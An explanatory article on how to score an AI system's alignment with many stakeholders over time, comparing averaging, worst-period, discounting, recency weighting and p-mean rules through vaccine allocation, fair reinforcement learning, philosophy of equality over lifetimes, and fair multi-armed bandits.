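# Scoring AI alignment over time: averages, worst periods, discounting and recency weighting

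## The four rules and what they are applied to

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Much of the research considers a single user or a single answer. Pluralistic alignment considers groups whose members disagree, and it becomes harder when a system makes many decisions over months or years. For example, an assistant that schedules shifts on a hospital ward may suit the night staff in March and the day staff in April. A single score for how well it served the ward has to combine those months, and different ways of combining them can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

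Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, ask how to evaluate such a system's alignment with a group of stakeholders, the people or groups whose interests its decisions affect. Time complicates the question. Stakeholders may change their minds, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a spread of answers that represented a population well at one date may represent it badly later. People can also have preferences about sequences, such as wanting dessert after the main course. Klassen and colleagues' main proposal is that when stakeholders conflict, a system that cannot satisfy everyone with one decision can sometimes satisfy different people with different decisions. They use the term temporal pluralism for a system reflecting different stakeholders' values at different times.

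The simplest version would satisfy each stakeholder for a fair fraction of the time, but this may be too simple because some periods may matter more than others and the system may have to plan ahead to serve someone later. The paper offers a general framework for scoring and leaves open which rule people should adopt.

### People and periods

A table with one row per stakeholder and one column per period is enough to state the scoring problem. A period is any stretch of time that receives one score, such as a round, a week or a year. The trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and decisions. Suppose a system serves two people for three weeks, and each person rates each week from 0 to 10.

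| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Bea | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

Reducing the table to one number requires deciding how to combine periods and how to combine people. These two decisions are easy to confuse. For example, a designer who promises to protect the "worst case" could mean the worst-off person (Bea, whose mean is 4), the worst period (week 1, whose mean is 3.5), or the worst single entry (the 1 that Amir gave in week 1, although Amir did better than Bea overall). A change that raises one of these can lower another.

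Such a promise is usually called maximin, which means choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. Philosophers associate maximin over people with John Rawls. The framework for temporal pluralism comes from a paper on fairness, *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which describes maximin over periods as "Rawlsian with respect to time".

### Four ways to combine periods

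A single row has scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one for each of n periods. The two weighted rules use a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average score | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n |
| Worst-period score | min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) |
| Discounted score | (x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹xₙ) / (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) |
| Recency-weighted score | (xₙ + γxₙ₋₁ + γ²xₙ₋₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹x₁) / (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) |

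Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps every score on the original scale. Many papers skip the division and report a sum, which gives the same ranking if the trajectories are equally long. Otherwise, unlike an average, a sum favors longer trajectories.

Four invented systems show how much the rules' results can differ. P peaks in the middle, S is steady, D declines and I improves. With γ at one half, discounting gives the four periods weights of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and recency weighting gives them the same weights in reverse order.

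| System | Period scores | Average | Worst period | Discounted | Recency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 10, 10, 3 | **6.25** | 2 | 5.27 | 5.73 |
| S | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9, 8, 4, 3 | 6 | 3 | **7.67** | 4.33 |
| I | 3, 4, 8, 9 | 6 | 3 | 4.33 | **7.67** |

Each rule has a different winner. P has the highest average despite a very poor first period. S has the best worst period but the lowest average of the four.

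D and I contain the same four numbers in opposite order, so their last two columns are swapped. Reversing any trajectory swaps its discounted and recency-weighted scores in this way. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes recency weighting for the fair allocation of resources and compares it to the discounting of future rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial, error and reward. The economic model in *Past and Future* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2024) also pairs the two. In it, a person's present satisfaction includes the memory of past consumption, and the person also draws utility from the anticipated satisfaction of future selves.

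The two rules are arithmetically symmetrical but behave differently as a trajectory grows. In a discounted sum, the first week always keeps its full weight, and each new week counts for less than the one before. Under recency weighting, each new week reduces the weight of all earlier weeks, so a bad start matters less over time. Kumar and Yeoh compute the recency-weighted total step by step, multiplying the old total by γ and adding the newest score. For system I, the successive totals are 3, 5.5, 10.75 and 14.375, and dividing the last by 1.875, the sum of the weights, gives 7.67. At γ = 0 only the latest period counts, and at γ = 1 all periods count equally.

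They argue for fading partly because people tend to forgive old wrongs and give distant events less weight. They also argue that learning algorithms work better with bounded quantities. A plain running total grows without limit, while the recency-weighted total can never exceed the highest possible period score divided by 1 − γ. They grant that full memory suits fields such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where the purpose is to correct old disparities.

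The rankings depend on the size of γ as much as on the direction of the weights. Under discounting, D scores higher than P only when γ is below about 0.93. Above that, the two tens in the middle of P's record put P ahead. Under recency weighting, I and P switch order when γ is about 0.91.

### p-means and Nash welfare

Between the average and the minimum lies a continuous family of rules, the p-means. For positive scores the p-mean is

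((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians use its limit there, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Economists call the product, or its root, Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. One score near zero lowers the geometric mean sharply, whatever the others are. If P's first score were 0.1 instead of 2, its ordinary mean would fall from 6.25 to about 5.8 and its geometric mean from 4.95 to 2.3.

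Which of the four systems scores highest depends on where p falls in this range. P leads at p = 1. At p = 0, D and I tie for the lead with 5.42, ahead of S with 5 and P with 4.95. At p = −1 (the harmonic mean), S leads with 5, against 4.88 for D and I and 3.87 for P. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p sometimes lead to dramatically different policies. They use p-means to combine the totals of different stakeholders, and cite a result that only p-means satisfy several standard requirements together, including monotonicity (raising someone's score never lowers the result) and symmetry (swapping people's scores doesn't change the result).

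*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) applies the same formula to the rounds of a learning process. Each round serves a different user, so the worst round is also the one that serves the worst-off person. For any p below 1, moving a little reward from a good round to a bad one raises the score. The method needs average rewards that are not negative, because the geometric mean is not meaningful when a period did net harm.

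When the entries are periods, symmetry means that their order cannot affect the result, so D and I tie at every value of p. Of the rules described so far, only discounting and recency weighting can distinguish an improving system from a worsening one, and neither gives special protection to a low score.

The rules also differ in how much an evaluator has to know. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of power, transport or network capacity, classifies rules for combining people's welfare by the comparisons they require. The minimum requires only knowing who is worse off. A sum requires a common unit, so that one point means the same for everybody. Nash welfare works without a common unit if each person has a benchmark from which to measure gains.

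Hall and colleagues suggest that a product could also suit periods scored on different scales. Suppose the first survey of the four systems had used a scale twice as long, so their first scores were 4, 10, 18 and 6. The mean would now rank D first, with 8.25 against 6.75 for P. All four products would double, so their order would stay the same.

### Status and checkpoints

The framework of Klassen and colleagues has three parts. A status function takes the trajectory up to some moment and returns one number per stakeholder, the status, which measures how well things have gone for that stakeholder so far. The status could be a running total, a discounted total or, for friends who dine together, a count of visits to each person's preferred kind of restaurant. A filter function returns 1 at moments that count as checkpoints and 0 at all others. An extended aggregation function combines the statuses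 from all the checkpoints into a single number, the temporal pluralism score. If U(t) is the list of statuses at time t and the checkpoints are t₁ to tₖ, the score is W(U(t₁), …, U(tₖ)), where W is the aggregation function.

Three familiar kinds of evaluation are special cases. End-only evaluation, which Alamdari and colleagues call "long-term", uses only the final status. Periodic evaluation uses the status at regular intervals, and anytime evaluation uses it after every step. They motivate the distinction with vaccine deliveries that are equal at the end but unequal along the way. Their filter can also select checkpoints by event rather than by time, for example each time another dozen doughnuts has been given out to a group of children. Frequent checkpoints are not always better, because a delivery robot halfway through its round will seem to neglect the people at the end of the route,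 and a high anytime score may be impossible to reach.

The four systems show what the filter can do when the status is the average of the period scores so far and the aggregation function takes the lowest status at any checkpoint.

| System | End only | Every second period | Every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.25 | 6 | 2 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| I | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |

P ranks first at the end, ties with D when there are two checkpoints, and ranks last when every period is a checkpoint. The right-hand column also differs from the earlier worst-period scores, where S was best and D scored only 3. D's last period was poor, but a strong start kept its running average at 6 or above throughout. The lowest status is a different measurement from the lowest period score, because a running average can stay high when a system has recently stopped serving someone.

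### People first or periods first

With several stakeholders, a scorer also has to choose whether to combine the table's numbers across people or over time first. The philosopher John Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls these the snapshot approach and the people approach. The snapshot approach produces one number for each period and then combines those over time, while the people approach produces one number for each person and then combines those across people.

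The order of aggregation matters when a designer uses different rules for people and periods, as in adding up scores over time while looking after the worst-off person. In the table for Amir and Bea, taking the minimum over people first gives weekly minimums of 1, 2 and 4, with a mean of 2.33. Taking the mean over periods first gives personal means of 6 and 4, with a minimum of 4. The order has no effect when the same p-mean is used for both people and periods. Using the mean for both gives 5 in either order, and using the minimum for both gives 1. In the dinner example, Klassen and colleagues avoid choosing an order by treating each person at each checkpoint as a separate individual and multiplying all the entries together. They mention both two-step orders as alternatives.

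In an example from Hall and colleagues, the order of aggregation reverses a ranking. A controller must assign a task to two agents in each of two periods, keeping the largest cost low. An agent who does the task alone bears a cost of 10 and the other bears nothing; if they split it, each bears 8. Aggregating over people first means taking the larger cost in each period and adding the results, which gives 16 for splitting the task both times and 20 for taking turns, so splitting is better. Aggregating over periods first means adding up each agent's costs and taking the larger total, which gives 16 for splitting and 10 for taking turns, so taking turns is better. A plain sum over agents and periods gives 32 for splitting and 20 for taking turns in either order.

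Chance adds a third direction in which to aggregate. Suppose a coin flip assigns the task each time. Each agent can expect a total cost of 10, but half the time the same agent does the task twice and bears 20. Averaging each agent's total over the coin flips and then taking the larger gives 10. Taking the larger total in each outcome and then averaging gives 15. Only the second figure reflects the risk that one agent does all the work.

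Broome argues that snapshots lose information that matters. Imagine a country in which two people are alive at any time, always at the same level of wellbeing. In one possible history each person lives twice as long as in the other. The two histories look identical at every moment, so the snapshot approach ranks them as equally good, yet longer lives seem better. The length of a life is visible only along a row of the table. One could accept this result and hold that only the amount of wellbeing matters, whoever enjoys it. Broome allows that this view has some philosophical support but rejects it as implausible. Alamdari and colleagues raise a similar problem about fairness. One might want a person's good and bad weeks to balance out, but a single number for each week does not show whose week was bad.

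Combining people first still has practical advantages. Hall and colleagues observe that people may find it fairer and easier to understand, since a household without power wants to know why its neighbour has power now. Compensation planned for later may also never arrive. In their simulation of household energy management, a plan that minimised the largest total cost gave one consumer no grid energy in the first steps and made up for it afterwards. A controller of this type carries out only the first step of each plan and then makes a new one, so the same consumer could be denied grid energy every time.

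## Vaccine deliveries that are equal at the end and unequal on the way

An agency has 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B, and can ship 20,000 a month. An economical plan sends everything to A for two months and then everything to B for two months. Another plan, which takes more work, sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both plans leave each country with 40,000 doses after four months. The example comes from Alamdari and colleagues, who suggest that the monthly split may seem fairer, particularly if earlier access means that fewer people fall ill.

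Each country's status is its running total of doses. Under the block plan, which serves A first, B's month-end totals are 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000. Under the even plan, both countries have 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. An evaluator who looks only at the final totals ranks the plans as equal, because both countries end with 40,000 doses under either plan. An evaluator who records the worse-supplied country's total every month gets an average of 15,000 for the block plan and 25,000 for the even plan. The lowest monthly figure is 0 under the block plan and 10,000 under the even plan.

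Frequent checks reveal inequality only if the rule for combining people's outcomes is sensitive to it. If the evaluator added the two countries' totals together each month, both plans would give 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, so they would tie again.

Averaging running totals also gives extra weight to early deliveries. A dose delivered in month 1 counts in all four running totals and one delivered in month 4 counts only in the last, so the average weights the four months' deliveries 4:3:2:1. Discounting also favors early benefits, but its weights fall by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Favoring early doses may suit vaccines, which protect people only after they receive them, but an evaluator could easily adopt this weighting without noticing.

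### Choosing the checkpoints

Two more plans show how much the results depend on when deliveries are checked. Each month, both plans send all 20,000 doses to one country. The alternating plan supplies the countries in the order A, B, A, B, and the mirrored plan in the order A, B, B, A. All figures in the table are in thousands of doses. The last three columns show the average of the worse-supplied country's running total over different sets of checkpoints.

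| Plan | Worse-supplied country's running total | Every month | Months 2 and 4 | Months 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0, 0, 20, 40 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Alternating | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Mirrored | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Even | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

With checks in months 2 and 4, the alternating plan looks as good as the even one. If the evaluator moves both checks a month earlier, the alternating plan looks as bad as the block plan, even though the deliveries and the number of checks are the same. A planner who knows the dates in advance could also make the totals match on those dates and ignore the weeks between.

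Checking every month removes this loophole, but a strict monthly standard would push the agency towards the even plan, which costs more because it needs eight shipments where the others need four. Tying checks to events helps with a different problem, which is that the evaluator could mistake a general delay for favoritism. A check after every 40,000 doses falls in months 2 and 4 if shipments arrive on time, and later if they are late.

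Philosophers who compare people's lives stage by stage face the same difficulty. Jecker (2023) notes that whether two people count as equal at a time depends, somewhat arbitrarily, on the segment of time chosen. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, describe a trade-off in which longer segments make the result less sensitive to small shifts in timing, but in the limit the only segment left is the whole life. For vaccines, the choice of segment can be based partly on the disease. If a few weeks without protection can lead to many deaths, a yearly check is too coarse, even if it is easier to administer.

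### Equal progress in COVAX

COVAX, the international facility that secured and shared out COVID-19 vaccines, adopted something close to a continuous standard. *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), an explainer for participating countries, sets out two phases. In phase 1, countries would receive doses in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20% of its people, or less if it had asked for less. Where possible, they were to reach the same coverage at the same time. Status here means coverage, the share of the population that the doses can serve, so a large and a small country could be level with very different numbers of doses.

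The explainer allows exceptions for small countries, where shipping doses for a tiny percentage of the population would be impractical. One shipment of a practical size might put such a country well ahead of the others for a while. An evaluator who checked after every delivery would record that lead as unfairness, although it comes only from the size of the shipment.

Phase 2 deliberately relaxed equal progress. If supply was severely short, countries that faced a greater threat or had more vulnerable populations and health systems would receive doses faster. Every country would still get the total it had requested, and the planners expected the delay for lower-risk countries to last weeks rather than months. This phase would lose points on a monthly equality score even if the faster deliveries went where they prevented the most deaths. Measuring status as protection relative to need would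 fix this, but it is much harder than counting doses.

Keeping deliveries equal along the way requires a record of who has received what. Alamdari and colleagues note that COVAX's allocation algorithm, described in WHO's *Allocation logic and algorithm to support allocation of vaccines* (2021), took past allocations as one of its inputs.

COVAX allocations were a poor guide to deliveries. *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines* (Yoo, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) reports that COVAX had allocated about 1.68 billion doses by 23 January 2022 and distributed about 1.03 billion, or 61%. Chad and Cambodia had similar populations (16.4 and 16.7 million) and similar allocations (3.86 and 3.93 million doses), but by that date Cambodia had received all of its doses and Chad about a third. The two countries therefore look nearly equal only if status is measured by doses allocated rather than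 doses delivered.

COVAX doses were also only part of the world's supply. Yoo and colleagues found that, after accounting for subsidies, COVAX benefited poorer countries more than richer ones, but not enough to reverse the overall inequality in vaccine distribution. Itad and 3ie, two research organizations that evaluated COVAX, found that its supply was broadly equitable by the end of 2021 but that coverage across countries was not. Many richer countries had bought vaccine directly from manufacturers. A scheme can therefore score well on its own deliveries while the people it serves remain far behind.

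### Who was ahead, and for how long

The alternating and mirrored plans have identical rows in the table of checkpoints, yet they treat the countries differently. Under the alternating plan, A is ahead after months 1 and 3, and B is never ahead. Under the mirrored plan, A is ahead after month 1 and B after month 3. A score that combines people first does not reflect this difference.

Alamdari and colleagues calculate unfairness separately for each stakeholder. At each checkpoint, they subtract the average status of all stakeholders from that stakeholder's own status. The result is positive if the stakeholder is ahead of the average and negative if it is behind. They add up these results over time to get the overall unfairness to that stakeholder. One possible score for the whole trajectory is the negative of the sum of the squares of these totals, so the best possible score is zero.

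Under the block plan, A's monthly figures in thousands of doses are +10, +20, +10 and 0, which total +40. B's total −40, so the plan's score is −3,200. Under the alternating plan, A's figures total +20 and the score is −800. Under the mirrored plan, A's figures are +10, 0, −10 and 0, which cancel, so the plan scores zero and ties with the even plan.

Leads and deficits cancel only if the evaluator adds them over time before squaring. If the evaluator squares first, a lead of 10 and a deficit of 10 each count as 100, and the scores become −1,200 for the block plan, −400 for both the alternating and the mirrored plans, and 0 for the even plan. An evaluator who adds first treats a later advantage as making up for an earlier disadvantage, while one who squares first treats them as two separate wrongs.

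### Training systems to keep progress equal

An automated system can pursue equal progress only if its decisions can depend on the past. Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in two small simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server chooses which of five customers gets it. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the doughnut goes to waste if the chosen customer is absent. A server that knows only who is at the counter cannot tell who has already had ten doughnuts and who has had none.

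Each customer's status is the number of doughnuts received so far. The score at each step is the sum of the logarithms of these numbers, with one added to each so that a customer with no doughnuts does not make the score infinitely bad. This is Nash welfare in logarithmic form, so a customer's first doughnut adds more than the tenth. A step with a wasted doughnut scores zero. Training used a different rule to combine the steps, discounting them by a factor of 0.95 per step. Seen from the start, the hundredth step has only about 0.6% of the weight of the first.

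The servers learned by reinforcement learning, with these forms of memory:

| Name | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Full | every customer's count |
| Min | how far each count exceeds the lowest one |
| Reset | every count, returned to zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | no explicit counts; a recurrent neural network learns what to retain |
| FairQCM | every customer's count, with extra imagined experiences during training |

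The paper proposes a method called FairQCM. For example, when the server gives a doughnut to a customer who has had three, the algorithm calculates what the same choice would have scored if the earlier counts had been different, and trains on those imagined cases too. Raising each of the five counts by either one or two gives 32 imagined cases for every real one. This works because past doughnuts affect the score but not who comes to the counter, so the algorithm can change the counts without guessing how the shop would have behaved.

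Over ten training runs of each method, FairQCM reached the highest Nash welfare. The recurrent network did better than some of the explicit memories and learned sooner to avoid waste, which the researchers attribute to its focus on the recent past. FairQCM also did best in a smaller version with three customers and 12 steps, which used tables of values instead of neural networks.

In the second simulation, which is closer to a real dispute, a bank makes one loan at each of 40 steps to one of four people, two in group A and two in group B. At the start, people in group A repay with probability 0.5 and people in group B with probability 0.9. Repayment raises the bank's profit and the borrower's credit score, and default lowers both. The fairness score at each step is minus the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups have received so far. The bank receives a large penalty if it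 ends with a profit margin below 10%.

The total includes the score at every step, so the order of the loans affects it greatly. Each group ends with 20 loans either way, but the undiscounted fairness scores add up to −20 if the bank alternates between the groups and −400 if it makes all 20 loans to one group before lending to the other.

FairQCM again achieved the best fairness score, and all the methods met the profit target. Lending equally probably made the target little harder to meet. A loan to group A initially has an expected profit of zero and a loan to group B one of 0.8, so equal lending still yields an average of 0.4 per loan. A higher target would have tested whether the methods could balance profit and fairness.

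The version of FairQCM used for lending stored only one group's lead over the other, which is enough because the fairness score there depends only on the difference between the groups. The doughnut score depends on the counts themselves, so a server can't determine it from differences alone. More generally, Alamdari and colleagues proved that adding a finite memory to the system's current state can make everyone's status readable at any moment only if the status takes a finite number of values. A running total without an upper limit breaks this condition, although it causes no difficulty over 40 or 100 steps.

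### Does the order matter if the totals are equal?

These simulations assume that inequality along the way is bad. The vaccine example may make this too easy to accept. Someone who catches the disease in month 1 gains little from a dose in month 3, so people who receive the same number of doses can still differ in total health. An evaluator who measured health might therefore prefer the even plan even when looking only at the end. A fair test needs people who do equally well overall and differ only in when they do well.

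Philosophers have looked for such cases in whole human lives. *Relational and Distributive Equality* (Cass 2023) discusses Unequal City, a case from the work of Dennis McKerlie and Juliana Bidadanure. Old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes and young people in lovely ones. The old enjoyed the same comfort when they were young, and the young will move into the same miserable homes when they grow old. Everyone's life contains the same good and bad years, yet at any moment the city is sharply divided. In Larry Temkin's version, quoted in *Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel 1997), one man is healthy, wealthy and loved while another begs in the street, and after forty years they change places.

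On the complete-lives view, such cases involve no inequality that matters. Thomas Nagel held that egalitarian principles concern the prospective quality of people's lives "as a whole, from birth to death". Cass gives the usual reasons for this view. A person remains the same person over time, so later benefits go to the same person who went without earlier. Some inequalities also reflect choices, such as working hard now to have more later, which are visible only over a long period, and choosing any shorter period seems arbitrary.

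McKerlie questioned this in *Equality and Time* (1989) and proposed the simultaneous segments view, which compares people at the same time and seeks to minimize the sum of the inequalities at each time. It does not compensate for past inequality. Suppose the agency has followed the block plan for two months, so A has 40,000 doses and B has none. If the agency applies the view to monthly deliveries, it should split the remaining shipments evenly, which leaves A with 60,000 and B with 20,000. If it applies the view to running totals, it should send everything to B. Whether past deliveries count therefore depends on which status the agency compares, even before it chooses a rule for combining periods.

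A table helps to distinguish the positions. Two people each live through two equally long periods. Their wellbeing is 9 in a good period, 5 in a middling one and 1 in a bad one.

| Case | Person 1 | Person 2 | Gap in lifetime totals | Sum of gaps at each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Together | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 0 | 16 |
| Permanent | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 16 | 16 |

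The complete-lives view treats the swap as no worse than two steady lives, while the simultaneous view treats it as no better than permanent disadvantage, as Galanis and Veneziani show with a similar example. Both results are hard to believe. If wellbeing rises with age, the simultaneous view also counts two people with identical lives as unequal because one was born a few years earlier.

Galanis and Veneziani prefer to compare corresponding stages of life, such as one person's childhood with another's. Ideally, everyone would then get the same sequence. Temkin's two men don't meet this ideal, but the residents of Unequal City do, since they all have a comfortable youth and a miserable old age. Galanis and Veneziani accept that result. They think a bleak old age for everyone is objectionable for reasons other than inequality between people, for example because people should have enough in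 every period.

Kappel goes further and argues that these cases should lead us to give up equality as the explanation. On the priority view, a benefit has more moral value when it goes to someone who is worse off. Improving the old people's homes in Unequal City would then be especially valuable because the residents are miserable, regardless of how the young live.

The usual way to separate equality from priority is to ask about levelling down, which means making some people worse off without making anyone better off. In the vaccine example, the agency could level down by storing A's early doses until B's are available, and then sending each country 20,000 doses in months 3 and 4. B would receive the same doses on the same dates as under the block plan, but A would receive its doses two months later. The two countries would be level at every checkpoint, so the unfairness score of Alamdari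 and colleagues would improve from −3,200 to a perfect 0. The worse-supplied country's running total would not change, so a score based on it would be the same for both plans. On the priority view, the storage plan is worse, because A loses something and nobody gains.

McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, largely agrees that priority is easier to defend than equality when comparing people at particular times, but disagrees with Kappel about lifetimes. If we can save either a twenty-year-old or a sixty-year-old, the younger person seems to have a stronger claim, which priority can explain only by looking at whole lives. McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, distinguishes two kinds of priority: one for people whose lives are going badly overall, and another for people who are badly off at a particular time. The second kind can favor saving resources to relieve someone's severe pain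 later over easing a milder pain now, so it does not always put present needs first.

The four cases in the table suggest why both kinds might be needed. One simple way to make gains count for more when people have less is to value wellbeing at its square root. Taking the square root for each person in each period and adding the results gives 8.9 for the steady case and 8 for each of the other three. The swap therefore scores worse than the steady case, but the same as permanent disadvantage. Taking the square root of each person's lifetime total instead gives 5.7 for permanent disadvantage and 6.3 for each of the other cases.

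Neither kind of priority distinguishes the swap from the case in which both people have their good and bad periods together. Someone who still thinks the swap is worse must have another reason, such as a concern for how people stand in relation to each other. Cass describes a society in which two castes take turns dominating each other, switching every twenty years, and agrees with Bidadanure that an inferior caste is objectionable even if everyone takes a turn in it. This reason is weaker for vaccines, because receiving doses first does not let one country dominate another.

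Cass adds that, for some goods, having more at one time of life doesn't make up for having less at another. Suppose we score how autonomously a person can live from 0 to 5, where 0 means that even the basic conditions are missing. One person scores 2 in the first half of life and 3 in the second, and another scores 5 and then 0. Their totals are equal, but the second person lives autonomously for only half of their life. Cass makes the same point about free speech, where a louder voice in youth does not compensate for silence in old age. A worst-period score is more informative than an average for such goods, but the case for an average is stronger for goods that people can store or borrow against, such as money.

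### Measuring what pooling removes

An evaluator who does add up periods can at least report how much inequality disappears in the process. Shorrocks (1978), in *Income Stability in the United States*, does this for incomes. Let I be a measure of inequality, and let wₖ be the share of all income that arrives in period k. The ratio is

R = I(totals over all periods) / (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₘIₘ).

R is long-run inequality divided by an average of the inequality in the separate periods. For most common inequality measures, R cannot exceed 1, because a person's long-run share of income is a weighted average of their shares in the separate periods, and averaging tends to pull extremes together. R is 1 if everyone's relative position stays the same and 0 if people's advantages cancel completely. Shorrocks uses 1 − R as a measure of mobility.

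Suppose that A receives 30,000 doses and B 10,000 in the first half of a year, then A receives 25,000 and B 35,000 in the second. With two recipients, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is the gap between them divided by twice their total. It is 0.25 in the first half and about 0.083 in the second. Weighted by each half's share of the doses (40% and 60%), the average is 0.15. Over the whole year, A receives 55,000 doses and B 45,000, for a coefficient of 0.05. R is therefore one third, which means that pooling the two halves removes two thirds of the inequality.

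Without the weights, pooling the two halves of the year can seem to increase inequality. If countries A and B each get 10,000 doses in the first half, and then A gets 60,000 and B gets 20,000 in the second, the Gini coefficients for the two halves are 0 and 0.25. Their plain average is 0.125, which is lower than the whole-year coefficient of 0.2. The weighted average is also 0.2, so R is 1.

For the two people in the table of cases, R is 0 if they swap and 1 if one is permanently worse off, a difference that does not show up in the simultaneous view. But when the evaluator applies R to monthly deliveries, it is also 0 for the block, alternating and mirrored plans, because in each plan a single country gets the whole delivery each month and the totals end equal. R measures how far advantages cancel, regardless of how long anyone had to wait. Shorrocks takes no position on whether advantages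 ought to cancel, and notes that the prospect of a better income later may be little consolation to someone who is poor now and cannot borrow against it.

In practice, much inequality remains after pooling. Shorrocks followed the earnings of American men who headed households from 1967 to 1975. With the Gini coefficient, R over the nine years was between 0.92 and 0.94 for men who were in their thirties, forties or fifties at the start. Adding up nine years of earnings removed less than a tenth of the inequality among these men because most of their advantages and disadvantages persisted. R was 0.84 for men in their twenties and 0.71 for those under 20, although the youngest group had only 33 members. An index more sensitive to low incomes gave lower ratios, such as 0.80 instead of 0.93 for men in their thirties.

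If incomes only fluctuate at random around fixed long-run levels, pooling two periods achieves roughly half of the eventual reduction in R and pooling three achieves two thirds, after which R levels off. If R keeps falling as the evaluator adds periods, that indicates people are changing places over longer stretches, so a short evaluation would overstate how unequal their totals will be.

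## A clinical trial in which early patients bear the cost of learning

Unlike a vaccine agency, which knows what it is handing out, doctors running a clinical trial don't yet know which treatment works best. To find out, they have to give some patients a worse one. These tend to be the early patients, while later patients benefit from what the doctors learned.

Computer scientists study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player faces k machines, or arms, which pay out at different unknown rates, and chooses one in each of T rounds. In the trial, the arms are treatments and each round is a new patient. An algorithm picks a treatment and observes how well it works for that patient. It has to balance exploration (trying treatments to learn about them) against exploitation (using the one that looks best so far). Since each round serves a different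 person, combining outcomes across periods is the same as combining them across people.

### One hundred patients

Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and the best treatment averages 0.9. In a trial of 100 patients, the expected result is 0.1 for each of the first 10 and 0.9 for each of the other 90. These expectations are taken before the trial begins, so they average over chance variation in earlier patients' results and any random choices the algorithm makes. The table compares this trial with three others.

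| Patients' expected results | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum | Last patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 0.1, then 90 at 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 at 0.01, then 95 at 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 99 at 0.1, then 1 at 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 at 0.1, then 990 at 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The mean of 0.82 doesn't show how unevenly the trial treats people, since it would be the same if all 100 patients expected 0.82. It is also higher for the second trial, although five patients in that trial expect almost nothing. The geometric mean is almost the same for both trials, because it treats five patients at 0.01 as equivalent to ten at 0.1. The harmonic mean is clearly higher for the first trial, but no patient in that trial expects its value of 0.50, and it would be the same if everyone expected 0.5.

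Neither the minimum nor the last patient's result reflects how many patients did badly. Both are the same in the first trial as in the third, where 99 of the 100 patients have an expected result of 0.1.

The fourth trial is the same as the first, but with 900 more patients. The ten early patients are no better off, yet the harmonic mean rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Most theorems about fair bandits show that a score approaches the best possible value as the trial gets longer. This example shows that a score can do so without any improvement for the early patients.

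### Nash regret and the failure of optimism

Bandit researchers usually report regret, the gap between the best treatment's average result, written μ*, and the score of the algorithm. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, compare three versions. Average regret subtracts the mean of the patients' expected results from μ*, and last-round regret subtracts only the last patient's. In the first trial these are 0.08 and 0. The authors object that average regret can be low even if doctors test drugs carelessly on the first patients, and that last-round regret leaves the test subjects out altogether. They propose Nash regret, which uses the geometric mean:

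Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T),

where m₁ is the first patient's expected result, and so on. In the first trial it is 0.18.

The standard algorithm for average regret is UCB (upper confidence bound). For each treatment, it adds an uncertainty bonus of √(2 log T / n) to the average result so far, where n is the number of patients who have received that treatment. It then picks the treatment with the highest total. The rule is optimistic about little-tested treatments because the bonus is larger when n is small.

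Barman and colleagues construct a case in which this rule fails badly. One treatment always scores 1, and the second has an average result of (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of patients, which is practically zero. In a trial of 1,000 patients, UCB gives the second treatment to 12 of them, so average regret is only 0.012. But the results of both treatments are so predictable that the 12 places in the queue are practically fixed in advance. The patients in those places have expected results near zero, which bring the whole product close to zero. Nash regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/T, or 0.999, and gets closer to 1 in a longer trial.

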